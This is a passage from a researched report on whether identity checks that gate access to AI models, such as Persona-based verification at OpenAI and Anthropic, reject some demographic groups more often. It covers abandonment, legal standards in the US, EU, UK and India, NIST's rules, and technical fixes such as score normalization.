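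Some persistent failures have nothing to do with faces or documents. In *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several developers quoted an error message showing that the system could not create a new identity check for them. One passed after waiting three or four months. Another failed again with a different type of ID. None of them mentions a demographic group, and people who pass at once rarely post about it, so the thread can't be used to estimate *p*.

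### People who give up or cannot start

The model assumes that a rejected person keeps trying, and its results are very sensitive to that assumption. In the most favourable row, where each attempt is a fresh chance, 0.1% of group A and 0.8% of group B end up without access. If a quarter of group A's rejected applicants and half of group B's quit after the first failure, those figures rise to 2.6% and 10.4%. These quitting rates are invented, but a difference is plausible, because someone whose face a bank's software has already failed to match has less reason to expect the next photo to work.

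Research on public services shows that some people delay or give up when asked to verify their identity, but not how often. According to Digital Government Hub's *Authentication + Accounts*, people who run into identity steps when they apply for US public benefits may find another path, delay their application or never apply. Login.gov's guide *Common Identity Verification Failures* lists users who decide to stop or not to submit their ID among the legitimate people who fail. It also says that success rates vary with a user's locality, documents and device.

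The point at which an identity check happens determines whether anyone notices the people it stops. Biometric Update's *Challenges remain in effective digital ID management for public benefits, report says* describes a review of benefit applications that require proof of identity. In 21 of them the identity step came before the applicant could begin, and in 11 it was part of the application. People who are stopped before they begin may never appear in the abandonment rate. The same would be true at an AI company that asks for ID before it opens an account.

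Vendors have published bigger numbers, but they are hard to apply here. ABBYY's *Factors Contributing to Citizen Onboarding Abandonment in Government* reports that one person in five drops out of digital registration, based on a 2022 survey of IT managers, not applicants. IDology's *As Social Distancing Drives Rapid Migration to Digital Platforms* (2020) reports that nearly half of consumers had abandoned an online sign-up in the past year because it was untrustworthy or too difficult. The share of people who gave up at least once will be much higher than the share of sign-ups that fail. Neither survey measured an identity check for an AI service.

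Some people refuse the check for privacy reasons. Biometric Update reported in *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* that Claude users objected to Persona partly because one of its backers, the investment firm Founders Fund, also has a stake in Anthropic. The market research firm Forrester predicted in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic would lose some users over the check. If one group trusts face software less than another, with good reason or not, that group would have less access even if the check worked equally well for both.

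Other applicants are stopped before they reach the camera. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an automated identity pipeline for consumer credit whose designers assumed that every applicant had a working mobile number and email address. About one in nine had only one, usually because they had lost access to an old email account, and could not finish the process however good their documents were. These applicants are separate from the roughly one in five admitted cases that the system passed to human reviewers.

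Anthropic's check needs a phone with a camera, and Daybreak Blue needs a physical security key. Nobody has published how many would-be users lack either. Each percentage point of a group that cannot start for lack of a device raises the group's share without access by almost a full point, and retries do not help these people.

### Who faces the check

The number of people affected depends on how many users the company asks to verify their identity. Anthropic described its check in April as applying to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. If it asked 1% of users in each group, then at the error rates in the middle row of the table, 5 of every 10,000 group A users and 10 of every 10,000 group B users would be left without access. If its fraud signals flagged group B users twice as often, the group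 B figure would be 20. If it checked everyone, the figures would be about 500 and 1,000.

Use of AI also differs between groups, most of all by age. In Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026), 66% of adults under 30 said they used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. If a check for all chatbot users rejected 10% of the younger users and 20% of the older ones, then among 1,000 adults in each age group it would turn away 66 younger people and 46 older people. Older users would be rejected at twice the rate, but a company that counted complaints would get most of them from younger users.

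Race makes less difference to who seeks access to AI models, except that Asian adults are more likely to use AI. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Asian adults use it, compared with 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults and 46% of white adults. The Asian figure covers only English speakers. A fault in reading Chinese names would therefore affect more people than the size of the Asian American population suggests. There is no sign that Black Americans would be under-represented among people asked to verify their identity.

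Chatbot use is a rough guide, though, because access checks tend to apply to the strongest and most specialised models. Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity. Women made up 12% of the sample, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Opus, the strongest model line in that comparison, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and 10% of ordinary conversations. The survey left out infrequent users and people who ignored the invitation, so the true share of women could be quite different.

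If applicants for gated models look like that sample, gaps between women and men will be hard to detect. Among 1,000 applicants, 120 would be women. A check that rejected 15% of them instead of 10% would turn away 18 rather than 12, and chance could easily produce a difference of six.

Users of advanced AI are also richer than average. In surveys from March and April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, found that 80% of Claude's weekly US users lived in households earning $100,000 or more. The figure was 60% for ChatGPT and 50% for all adults. Only 201 respondents used Claude, but even the low end of the estimate, 75%, is far above the national share. Many of these people presumably have a recent phone and a valid passport, which would put their rejection rate below that of GSA's volunteers.

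Unequal access to an approved employer can widen the gap more than unequal accuracy in the software. Suppose 1,000 security researchers in each group want OpenAI's reduced refusals, and 800 in group A but only 500 in group B can get them through an approved employer. The other 200 in group A and 500 in group B must pass the check on their own. At the middle row's error rates, 10 people in group A and 51 in group B would be left without access. If the error rate were 5.0% for both groups, the numbers would still be 10 and 25.

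OpenAI's forum shows an informal version of the same advantage. One developer who couldn't verify an organisation made his wife an administrator, and she passed with her own ID. Others did the same with colleagues, although it failed for at least two people. A developer with nobody to ask can't do this. The workaround also defeats the purpose of the check, since OpenAI then holds the identity of someone who may never use the model.

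### Would the gap count as discrimination?

In American employment law, the four-fifths rule is a familiar test for unequal outcomes. Under guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies compare the rates at which a hiring procedure selects people from different groups. They generally treat a rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover jobs, not access to AI models, but people often apply the rule in other settings.

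The illustrative check passes the four-fifths rule easily. It accepts 90% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 89%. Because the rule compares acceptance rates, not rejection rates, group B's rejection rate could reach 28%, nearly three times group A's 10%, before the ratio fell below four-fifths.

The rule could reverse the published verdicts in GSA's trial. Fatima and colleagues called Dingo inequitable, but at the edge of its band it accepted about 79% of Black participants and 86% of others, a ratio of 92%, which would pass. Hedgehog had no flagged groups, but within its band it could have accepted 55% of one group and 39% of another, a ratio of 70%, which would fail.

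The 89% would not prove fairness under the guidelines, because a difference this small can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. With thousands of applicants, the difference between 80% and 90% would be statistically significant. The guidelines also call for employers to keep records by race and sex, and if an employer has kept none, the agencies may in some circumstances infer adverse impact.

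Scholars have criticized the rule from the start. The paper *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls it arbitrary and says the guidelines do not discuss significance testing. The second criticism is a little unfair, because the guidelines do mention statistical significance, although they prescribe no test.

The rule may also be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the timetable called for final action in November 2026, to take effect from January 2027.

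### Is a rejected person worse off than with no check at all?

When OpenAI introduced organisation verification, it said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules, and that the check would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else, as quoted in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. It makes the same case for security work, where it expects to widen access as verification and misuse monitoring improve. This implies that without them it would keep the restrictions on for everybody.

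On that view, the middle row of the table describes a gain, because about 95% of group A and 90% of group B get fewer refusals than they would without the check. The people it wrongly rejects are no worse off.

The argument is strongest for Daybreak, because a rejected researcher keeps the standard model. It is weaker where the check controls access to something people already had. OpenAI says that failing verification does not affect existing access, but one company on the forum reported that it had verified, used an image model for months, then lost access overnight and could not verify again. That company's situation should be compared with the access it had the day before.

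The company's reasons for the check also matter. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested several likely motives besides safety, including protecting the models from theft and enforcing limits on use. These are an analyst's guesses, but if they are right, OpenAI might have released the models without a check had it found another way to protect its business. In that case, it would not be true that nobody would have access without the check.

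Someone who loses nothing in absolute terms can still fall behind competitors, which worried one rejected developer on the forum. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* describes an Anthropic study in which stronger models negotiated better prices, and users of weaker models did not realise they were at a disadvantage. If that applies outside the experiment, some people who settle for a weaker model will get worse deals without knowing it.

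The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the ID checks and face scans used under age-verification laws are deeply discriminatory and shut out the people who rely on the internet most (EFF, 2025). Those laws cover pornography and social media, which have a far broader range of users than the well-paid programmers who dominate Anthropic's survey. Among people seeking access to gated models, EFF's description fits a minority, such as a freelancer, student, or recent immigrant with one unfamiliar document and no employer to vouch for them. It fits ChatGPT's age check better, because anyone can be asked to take it.

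How much these people lose depends on the task. In OpenAI's example, the standard GPT-5.5 refused to demonstrate the published flaw but still offered rules for spotting an attack in system logs and instructions for fixing the flaw. A defender who only needs to find and patch the flaw therefore loses little, but one who must prove that the patch works has to write the attack by hand or find another tool. OpenAI also says that its first specialised cyber model was trained mainly to refuse less and was not much more capable, so for the tasks in that example, verification reduced refusals more than it added ability.

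A rejected user can turn to other companies. One developer on the forum announced a move to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many firms' models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, involve no identity check by the model's developer. They tend to trail the best closed models, and the largest need expensive hardware, so they suit skilled researchers with a budget better than students with only a laptop.

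These alternatives weaken both sides' arguments. The better the open-weight models are, the less a wrongly rejected defender loses, and the less a gate does to stop an attacker, who can download the same files. A company therefore can't consistently play down the harm to rejected users by pointing to good substitutes and also claim that its gate keeps a dangerous capability from attackers.

Lawful users who are rejected also lose time. A developer who has to wait three or four months for another attempt could miss the whole period in which a newly published flaw is most dangerous. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that serve its purpose about equally well should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. This principle suits the problem better than the four-fifths rule does. It would require a company to compare its check with a better check as well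 as with no check.

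## What do laws and standards require of these checks?

NIST has the most specific rules on unequal error rates, but they bind federal services, not AI companies. The laws that apply to AI companies forbid discrimination in general terms or restrict the use of biometric data, and they set no maximum error rate for any group. A rejected person who sues usually has to prove that error rates differ between groups, using data that only the company or its vendor holds.

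### The limits in NIST's guidelines

The current rules for checking identities are in the fourth revision of NIST's standard, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*. Each step of the check has different limits:

| Step | Most genuine people a service may reject | Limit for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 10% of genuine documents | None |
| Liveness check | No limit | None stated |
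| Face match | 1% | At most 25% above the overall rate |

The only explicit limit on demographic gaps therefore applies to the step that usually makes the fewest errors. For the liveness check, NIST limits only the share of fake faces that get through, which must be below 7%. A service that rejected 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces would turn away 10.9% of applicants, plus anyone the liveness check stopped. It would still comply, even if most of the rejected documents belonged to one group.

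The 25% cap is also looser than it sounds because it compares each group with the whole population, including that group. Suppose half of a service's applicants are women and the overall false non-match rate is 1%. The cap allows a rate of 1.25% for women, which would put men at 0.75%, so women would fail two-thirds more often. The cap is hard to verify for small groups. Among 500 people, a 1% rate means five failures and a 1.25% rate means about six, so one chance failure could decide the result.

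The cap also applies to false matches, where it should be much harder to meet. In Grother's chart, one algorithm's false match rates differed more than 200-fold between groups, and raising the threshold would lower every group's rate but might not narrow the ratio. But the rule does not specify whether testers must compare people with strangers from their own group, as Grother did, or with random strangers, which would make the gaps look smaller. It requires testers to consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, but does not list race, region of birth or disability.

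The required testing goes well beyond what vendors now publish. Temoshok and colleagues require periodic independent tests of the face-matching and liveness software, including its performance across demographic groups. Providers must also assess the software under conditions similar to real use, on the devices their users are likely to have. They must publish the results, although a summary is enough if it covers the groups tested.

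People who fail a check also have some protection. A provider must offer a way to resolve complaints about failed checks, make that process easy to find, and assess whether it works. If a search of stored faces suggests that an applicant already has an account, a person must review the match before the provider can refuse the applicant. NIST gives twins as an example of people who might be wrongly matched. For other failures, it recommends a "trusted referee", a trained staff member who can decide unusual cases, for instance by looking at proof of a recent name change. Staff who compare faces must take a test of that skill every year.

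### What changed between the drafts and the final text

NIST finished the revision after four years, two drafts and 6,000 public comments, according to Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025). The drafts used the word "equity" more than 30 times. The final text replaced it with "customer experience" and came out after the Trump administration had begun removing diversity programmes from government.

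Some of the requirements changed along with the vocabulary, as a comparison with the second draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024), makes clear:

| Subject | Draft, August 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Face-matching performance across groups | "Similar" | At most 25% worse than overall |
| Significant gaps that a provider discovers | Must act quickly to close them and help the people affected | No specific duty |
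| Assessment of unequal outcomes | Required and public | A customer experience assessment, with a summary for client services |
| Trusted referee after a failed face match | Required | Recommended |
| Testing after a software update | Independent retest required | Internal testing recommended |
| False alarms in duplicate searches | Limit applied to each group | One overall limit |
| Fake faces accepted by the liveness check | Under 15% | Under 7% |

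The final text is weaker in some ways but easier to test, because a tester can check a 25% cap, whereas experts could disagree about what counts as "similar" performance. For a rejected applicant, though, losing the guarantee of a human referee probably matters more, because a person can correct a mistake whatever caused it.

Two of the changes could increase false rejections. A vendor may have to make its liveness check stricter to keep the share of fakes it accepts below 7%. Earlier in the revision, Biometric Update reported, NIST reduced the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which requires a stricter matching threshold.

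### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compare

NIST's guidelines cover federal online services, apart from national security systems. NIST says private organisations "may consider" using them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have no duty to follow them. The guidelines are still useful for assessing the procedures that both companies publish.

| NIST's rule | OpenAI, organisation verification | Anthropic, identity check |
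|---|---|---|
| Way to resolve a failed check (required) | Appeal only where offered | Several attempts, then a help form |
| Trained person after an automated failure (recommended) | Nobody can override the result | Staff can see the records and promise to "take a look" |
| Human review before refusal over a duplicate face (required) | No rule public | No rule public |
| Test results, including by group (public) | None | None |

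Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting NIST's rules on failures, although it does not commit to having a trained reviewer make the decision. OpenAI's procedure would fall short in at least one common situation. On OpenAI's forum, the user ryanlldridge described sending a screen capture by mistake instead of a photo of the physical ID. The settings page then showed that verification was not available to the organisation. According to a reply, a rejected organisation can lose the chance to try again.

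OpenAI may reject someone whose documents do not match their account after a name change, whereas NIST recommends offering a referee who can look at evidence of the change. NIST recognises that an expired ID can still help to prove identity but lets each provider set its own policy, and both AI companies refuse expired IDs.

A NIST rule gives some support to OpenAI's secrecy. It requires providers to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details were correct, because criminals use such hints to fix errors in stolen data. But it covers only the details applicants supply about themselves, such as a date of birth.

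Persona could bring the federal rules into AI companies' checks indirectly. Biometric Update's *Persona awarded FedRAMP Moderate Authorization status* lists among Persona's credentials a certification by the Kantara Initiative, a private body that assesses identity services against NIST's guidelines, but does not say which revision of the guidelines it covers. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara published its criteria for the new identity-checking rules only in March 2026, and that older certificates remain valid until a company's next three-yearly assessment. Persona's certificate may therefore predate the 25% cap, and even a new one would not necessarily cover the settings that OpenAI or Anthropic chose.

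### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that recognise faces. But the high-risk list leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be, such as those that match a selfie to a licence photo.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that such systems have a minor impact on people's rights compared with systems that can identify crowds without their involvement. This distinction is sensible if the danger is surveillance, but it overlooks the harm to someone whom the software wrongly turns away. Because of the exclusion, the high-risk rules do not require the vendor to examine its training data for bias or tell customers how accurate the system is for particular groups.

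A search for duplicate accounts compares one face with many, so the EU AI Act's exclusion for one-to-one identity verification does not cover it. The search is probably not on the Act's high-risk list anyway, because the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and an applicant who takes a selfie is involved. It is less clear whether age estimation is high-risk. The list includes systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, but the Act's preamble ties these to the sensitive data in EU privacy law, which do not include age.

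The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It gives the main responsibility to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Forrester describes Anthropic as the controller for its identity check, so Anthropic cannot simply refer complaints to Persona.

The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, and a private company usually needs the person's explicit consent to process it. That consent must be freely given. If the only alternative to the face scan is losing an account, a regulator could well decide that the user had no real choice.

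Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful to people the software has rejected. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company relies on consent or a contract to make such decisions, the person has the right to human intervention and can contest the result. OpenAI's rule that nobody can manually override a result seems hard to reconcile with that right.

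But the effect must be significant. Losing an account that a freelancer's income depends on probably qualifies, but being rejected by Daybreak may not, because the applicant keeps ChatGPT with its standard safeguards. A company might also argue that it makes the decision and Persona's software only supplies information. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automated credit score is itself a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

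EU equality law covers the gap more directly. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, including those offered by private companies. EU law has no equally broad protection against age discrimination in services. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required online shops to make their identification methods accessible to disabled people. It arguably covers identity checks for a paid AI subscription, depending on whether the check counts as part of the sale.

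GDPR also makes the gap harder to measure. It treats race as sensitive data, so a company that wants to compare rejection rates by race needs a legal ground for recording it.

### Britain and the Uber Eats case

Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public. Under the Act, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the provider cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over whether the check is proportionate, including whether another vendor or a human reviewer could have protected the model with fewer wrongful rejections. The Act does not specify whether it covers services supplied from abroad, so a claimant might first have to establish that it does.

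The best-known British case about a failed face check never reached that argument. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* reports that Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019 and had repeated trouble with the selfies the app required. The company removed him in 2021. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* notes that Uber used the check to meet its UK licensing requirements and that couriers could not work without passing it.

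Manjang brought a tribunal claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*, reports that Uber Eats tried to have it struck out. The judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, while the case was still at a preliminary stage.

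The case shows how little a rejected person may know at the start. Biometric Update reported that Manjang applied to amend his claims three times as Uber Eats revealed more about its process. The company maintained that people took part in the checks, but he claimed that nobody had reviewed his. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he has since returned to the app. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether the software discriminated, and no error rates by race became public.

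Manjang had lost his income, and his union and the equality commission paid for the case. Someone refused access to an AI model would usually have less money at stake and would sue as a customer in a county court. Few people would start such a case without similar funding.

Britain's Equality Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and it generally treats a severe disfigurement as a disability. A person with facial paralysis could therefore ask for a check that does not require a smile, without having to show how often the software fails people like them.

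Nationality counts as part of race under the Act. Banning a customer in Britain for holding a Russian passport could therefore be direct discrimination, which a company cannot normally defend as proportionate. Anthropic has not confirmed that it bans customers for this reason.

### What a rejected person has to prove

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, got further than Manjang in testing the evidence. During the pandemic, her university used Proctorio, software that monitored students through their webcams in online exams. She complained that it didn't detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it.

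In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, decided that Pocornie had presented enough facts to presume discrimination. The university then had to prove otherwise, and it submitted records from the software. In October 2023 the institute concluded that the university had not discriminated against her by using Proctorio, but had discriminated in the careless way it handled her complaint. The institute's decisions are not binding.

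The law helped Pocornie by shifting the burden of proof to the university, but the university and its supplier held the logs. An applicant to an AI company would be in the same position, and the company could blame her particular failure on glare, a weak connection or a worn card.

Even a large gap in group statistics may leave it unclear whether the gap caused a particular person's rejection. If a check wrongly rejects 10% of applicants in most groups and 20% in one group, about half the wrongful rejections in that group would have happened without the gap, and nobody can tell from the statistics which ones.

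In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a promotion test that ethnic minority and older staff passed less often, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why their group did worse. They must still show that the test put them at that disadvantage, and an employer can respond that someone failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. Someone challenging an identity check would therefore need reliable pass rates by group, but would not have to prove whether the camera, the training data or the threshold caused the gap.

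### The United States

American civil rights law protects customers less reliably. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits race discrimination in "public accommodations" such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a federal court in Virginia held that Title II did not cover online chat rooms. Title II also does not prohibit discrimination by sex or age.

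Another federal law, Section 1981, guarantees people the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It can apply to online companies, but the claimant must prove intentional discrimination. Showing that software accidentally fails Black applicants more often would not prove intent, and showing that the company knew about the gap would probably not be enough by itself.

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people from discrimination, but federal courts disagree about whether it covers businesses with no physical premises. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act does apply to online businesses, but it generally requires proof of intentional discrimination unless the conduct also violates the federal law.

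President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on "disparate impact", the American term for a neutral practice that affects groups unequally. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order cannot repeal statutes, and it does not stop private lawsuits or bind the states.

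The order probably has little direct effect on access to AI models, because disparate-impact claims are mainly available in areas such as employment and housing and rarely cover ordinary customers. But it makes federal agencies less likely to investigate a gap and obtain records that an individual cannot. NIST nevertheless published its 25% cap three months after the order.

Consumer protection law may also apply to these checks. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years. The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair practices, and its complaint cited the company's failure to test the system's accuracy. To use that power here, the FTC would have to show that wrongful rejection causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and a refused login is a less obvious injury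 than a false accusation of shoplifting.

### India's ruling on blinking

India's Supreme Court has gone further than courts elsewhere in ordering changes to liveness checks. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, tried to open an account at an ICICI bank branch in July 2023. NDTV reported that staff insisted she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible. The court heard her petition with one from Amar Jain and decided both on 30 April 2025 in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (Mahadevan, 2025).

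Simte's *Access Denied?* (2025) says that India's digital know-your-customer (KYC) checks were designed without accounting for disabled users. India's Supreme Court ruled on the checks under the country's disability law and the constitutional right to life. Supreme Today's *Digital KYC Must Be Accessible To Persons With Disabilities* (2025) reports that the court directed regulators to provide other ways for customers to show they are live, so that blinking is no longer compulsory. The directions also cover sign language interpretation, audio descriptions and Braille, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible*. The court also wanted people to review rejected applications and have the power to override the software.

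In August 2025, India's central bank sent banks, payment companies, credit agencies and others a circular on complying with the Supreme Court's April 2025 ruling (RBI's *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025)). The circular was not addressed to AI companies. An Indian user rejected by Persona's liveness check could cite the court's reasoning, but would need another case or a new rule to make OpenAI or Anthropic follow it.

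Prasun could show that the check required something she was physically unable to do, so the petitioners did not have to estimate an error rate. A Black applicant for whom a camera fails one time in five cannot make such a simple argument, because the next attempt might work.

### Do new AI rules that call for identification also call for fairness?

No AI bill or order of 2026 appears to require both that customers be identified and that the checks work equally well for every group. A US order in June 2026 restricted access by nationality and led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but public accounts of the order mention no accuracy standard for nationality checks.

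In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing companies verify the identity of foreign customers, partly to detect foreign groups training powerful AI models. The proposal would have required companies to adopt procedures for verification and for cases where it failed, but it set no limit on error rates for demographic groups. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill of October 2025, would make chatbot companies verify users' ages. As introduced, it restricted what companies could do with the data but did not require equal accuracy across demographic groups.

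Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. Guidance that the regulator, Ofcom, issued in January 2025 requires these checks to be fair as well as accurate, which includes avoiding or minimising bias. Companies that use AI for the check should test it on diverse data. Ofcom sets no figure for an acceptable error gap between demographic groups, so a company has more freedom to judge its own results than a US federal service has under NIST's cap.

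## Which designs narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

Replacing outdated face-finding software is the best-supported option and costs little. In the Homeland Security kiosk study, a newer neural network found every face in pictures where the old method missed an estimated quarter of people with the darkest skin. Researchers have tested most other technical fixes only on stored photographs. Government services already use digital licences, video calls and post offices to check identity, but do not appear to have published results by demographic group. Nobody seems to have tested any of these options on people applying for access to an AI model.

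| Step | Option | Evidence that it narrows a gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Newer face-finding software | Tested on photos of 624 volunteers | Little |
| Selfie | Exposure set for the face | Tests on stored photos | Slower capture |
| Face match | Vendor chosen on results by group | Some vendors' gaps have narrowed | Fewer vendors to choose from |
| Face match | Adjusted scores or thresholds | Tests on research collections | Can raise rejections in some groups |
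| Document | Passport chip or digital licence | In use, no results by group | Does not help people without one |
| After rejection | Video call or post office | In use, no results by group | Staff and waiting time |
| Access rules | Narrower gates, reasons, appeals | Little or none | Some help to attackers |

### Better selfies

Software often cannot repair a selfie that is too dark. Raising the contrast also amplifies noise, which face recognition software may mistake for facial features, according to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022). The app therefore has to get the lighting right before it takes the picture, or ask for another one. A quality check is meant to prompt a better photo, so people of every skin colour must be able to pass it.

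An app can do this by measuring brightness on the face alone and ignoring the window behind it. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) suggests a target of 160 to 205 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Photos from a real operation with controlled lighting covered a range about four times as wide. But the target is based on false matches, so it may not be the best one for avoiding wrongful rejections. Using it as a pass mark would also do harm, because some people with dark skin could not reach it with a cheap phone in a dim room.

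Software that judges exposure from skin can also mistake a dark face for a dark picture. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) tested the white of the eye instead and found that it predicted matching errors as well as skin did. Too little light harmed people with lighter and darker skin about equally, while too much harmed people with darker skin more. An app that brightens every dark face could therefore make some of them too bright.

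Retakes cost the company little but can help impostors. NIST lets a liveness check accept up to 7% of fakes. At that rate, an attacker with three independent attempts would pass the liveness check about 20% of the time. NIST's limit for the face match is one false match in 10,000, so three attempts raise the risk only to about three in 10,000. A company can therefore allow more retakes after a failed match than after a failed liveness check. Warning a user that the picture is too dark before either check runs gives an attacker no extra chance.

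Passive liveness checks don't require the timed gestures that older people failed more often in Homeland Security's tests, but only one of the 12 passive systems in the 2025 rally also stopped enough attacks. A company could instead keep the gestures and let people choose one they can perform.

### Choosing a vendor

An AI company can ask its vendor which face-matching algorithm it uses and look up that algorithm's results by group in NIST's tables. The choice matters because vendors have improved in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive algorithms from leading companies and found that some had cut both the difference and the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years. Others had reduced only the difference, and for some the ratio had grown. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the federation that NIST's evaluations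 had helped his company find and reduce racial gaps.

But the face match usually causes few of the rejections, so a company would gain more by comparing whole identity checks. In GSA's trial, moving from the worst product to the best would have let through 4,260 more of every 10,000 genuine people. Fatima and colleagues did not name the products, so an AI company would have to run its own trial. It would need to set every product to stop the same share of impostors, because otherwise the most lenient product would look like the fairest.

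### Adjusting scores or thresholds

A company can also keep its algorithm and treat the scores differently. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier invented example, the owner could raise the threshold for group C alone, because comparisons between strangers in that group scored higher. That would protect group C from impostors but turn away more of its genuine applicants, the people an access gate is most likely to harm.

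*Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the scores and keeps one threshold. One of its methods calculates the average, μ, and spread, σ, of the scores from comparing different people within each group. It then replaces a raw score *s* with (*s* − μ) / σ, which measures how far the score is above that group's average, relative to the spread. Suppose the average is 30 in one group and 40 in another, with a spread of 10 in both. A raw score of 62 becomes 3.2 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, so a threshold of 3 would accept it only in the first group.

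This method aligns different groups' scores for pairs of strangers but can widen the gap between their scores for photos of the same person, so Linghu and colleagues also tried versions that use both kinds of scores. Most versions made five face-matching models fairer on two photo collections without making them less accurate. The tests allowed one false match in 1,000, ten times NIST's limit for identity services.

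Both approaches treat people differently because of their group, and many people object to that even when the aim is fairness. Since 1991, US law has banned employers from adjusting hiring test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban does not cover access to AI models, but the same objection applies. Another problem is that most IDs do not state race, so the company would have to ask, and an impostor could claim to belong to whichever group had the loosest rule.

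Some corrections need no group labels. A facial recognition algorithm places similar faces near each other, as if on a map, and the same similarity score can mean a likely match in one part of the map and a doubtful one in another. In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a small model on pairs of faces known to match or not. The model uses a pair's position on the map to convert its score into a probability of a match.

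The table shows the share of genuine pairs that three open face models accepted on the RFW collection, at one false match in 1,000.

| | ArcFace R100 | AdaFace | MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.7% | 70.8% | 49.6% |
| Separate threshold for each group | 63.9% | 74.1% | 52.1% |
| Brown and Russell's density version | 64.9% | 72.4% | 46.6% |

The label-free method did better than separate thresholds with one model and worse with two others. With MagFace, it accepted fewer genuine pairs than MagFace did without correction. But when Brown and Russell averaged over all possible thresholds, it was better at telling genuine pairs from pairs of strangers in the worst-served group, Asian faces. That average is less relevant to an applicant, who faces a single strict threshold.

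All the acceptance rates are low because RFW pairs people with strangers who look like them. With a different model, Linghu and colleagues found that acceptance rose from 63.0% to 89.7% when they drew the pairs at random. Brown and Russell warn that a correction may not carry over to new cameras or populations. A vendor would have to refit the correction on selfies and licence portraits from enough people in every group.

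### Better evidence from documents

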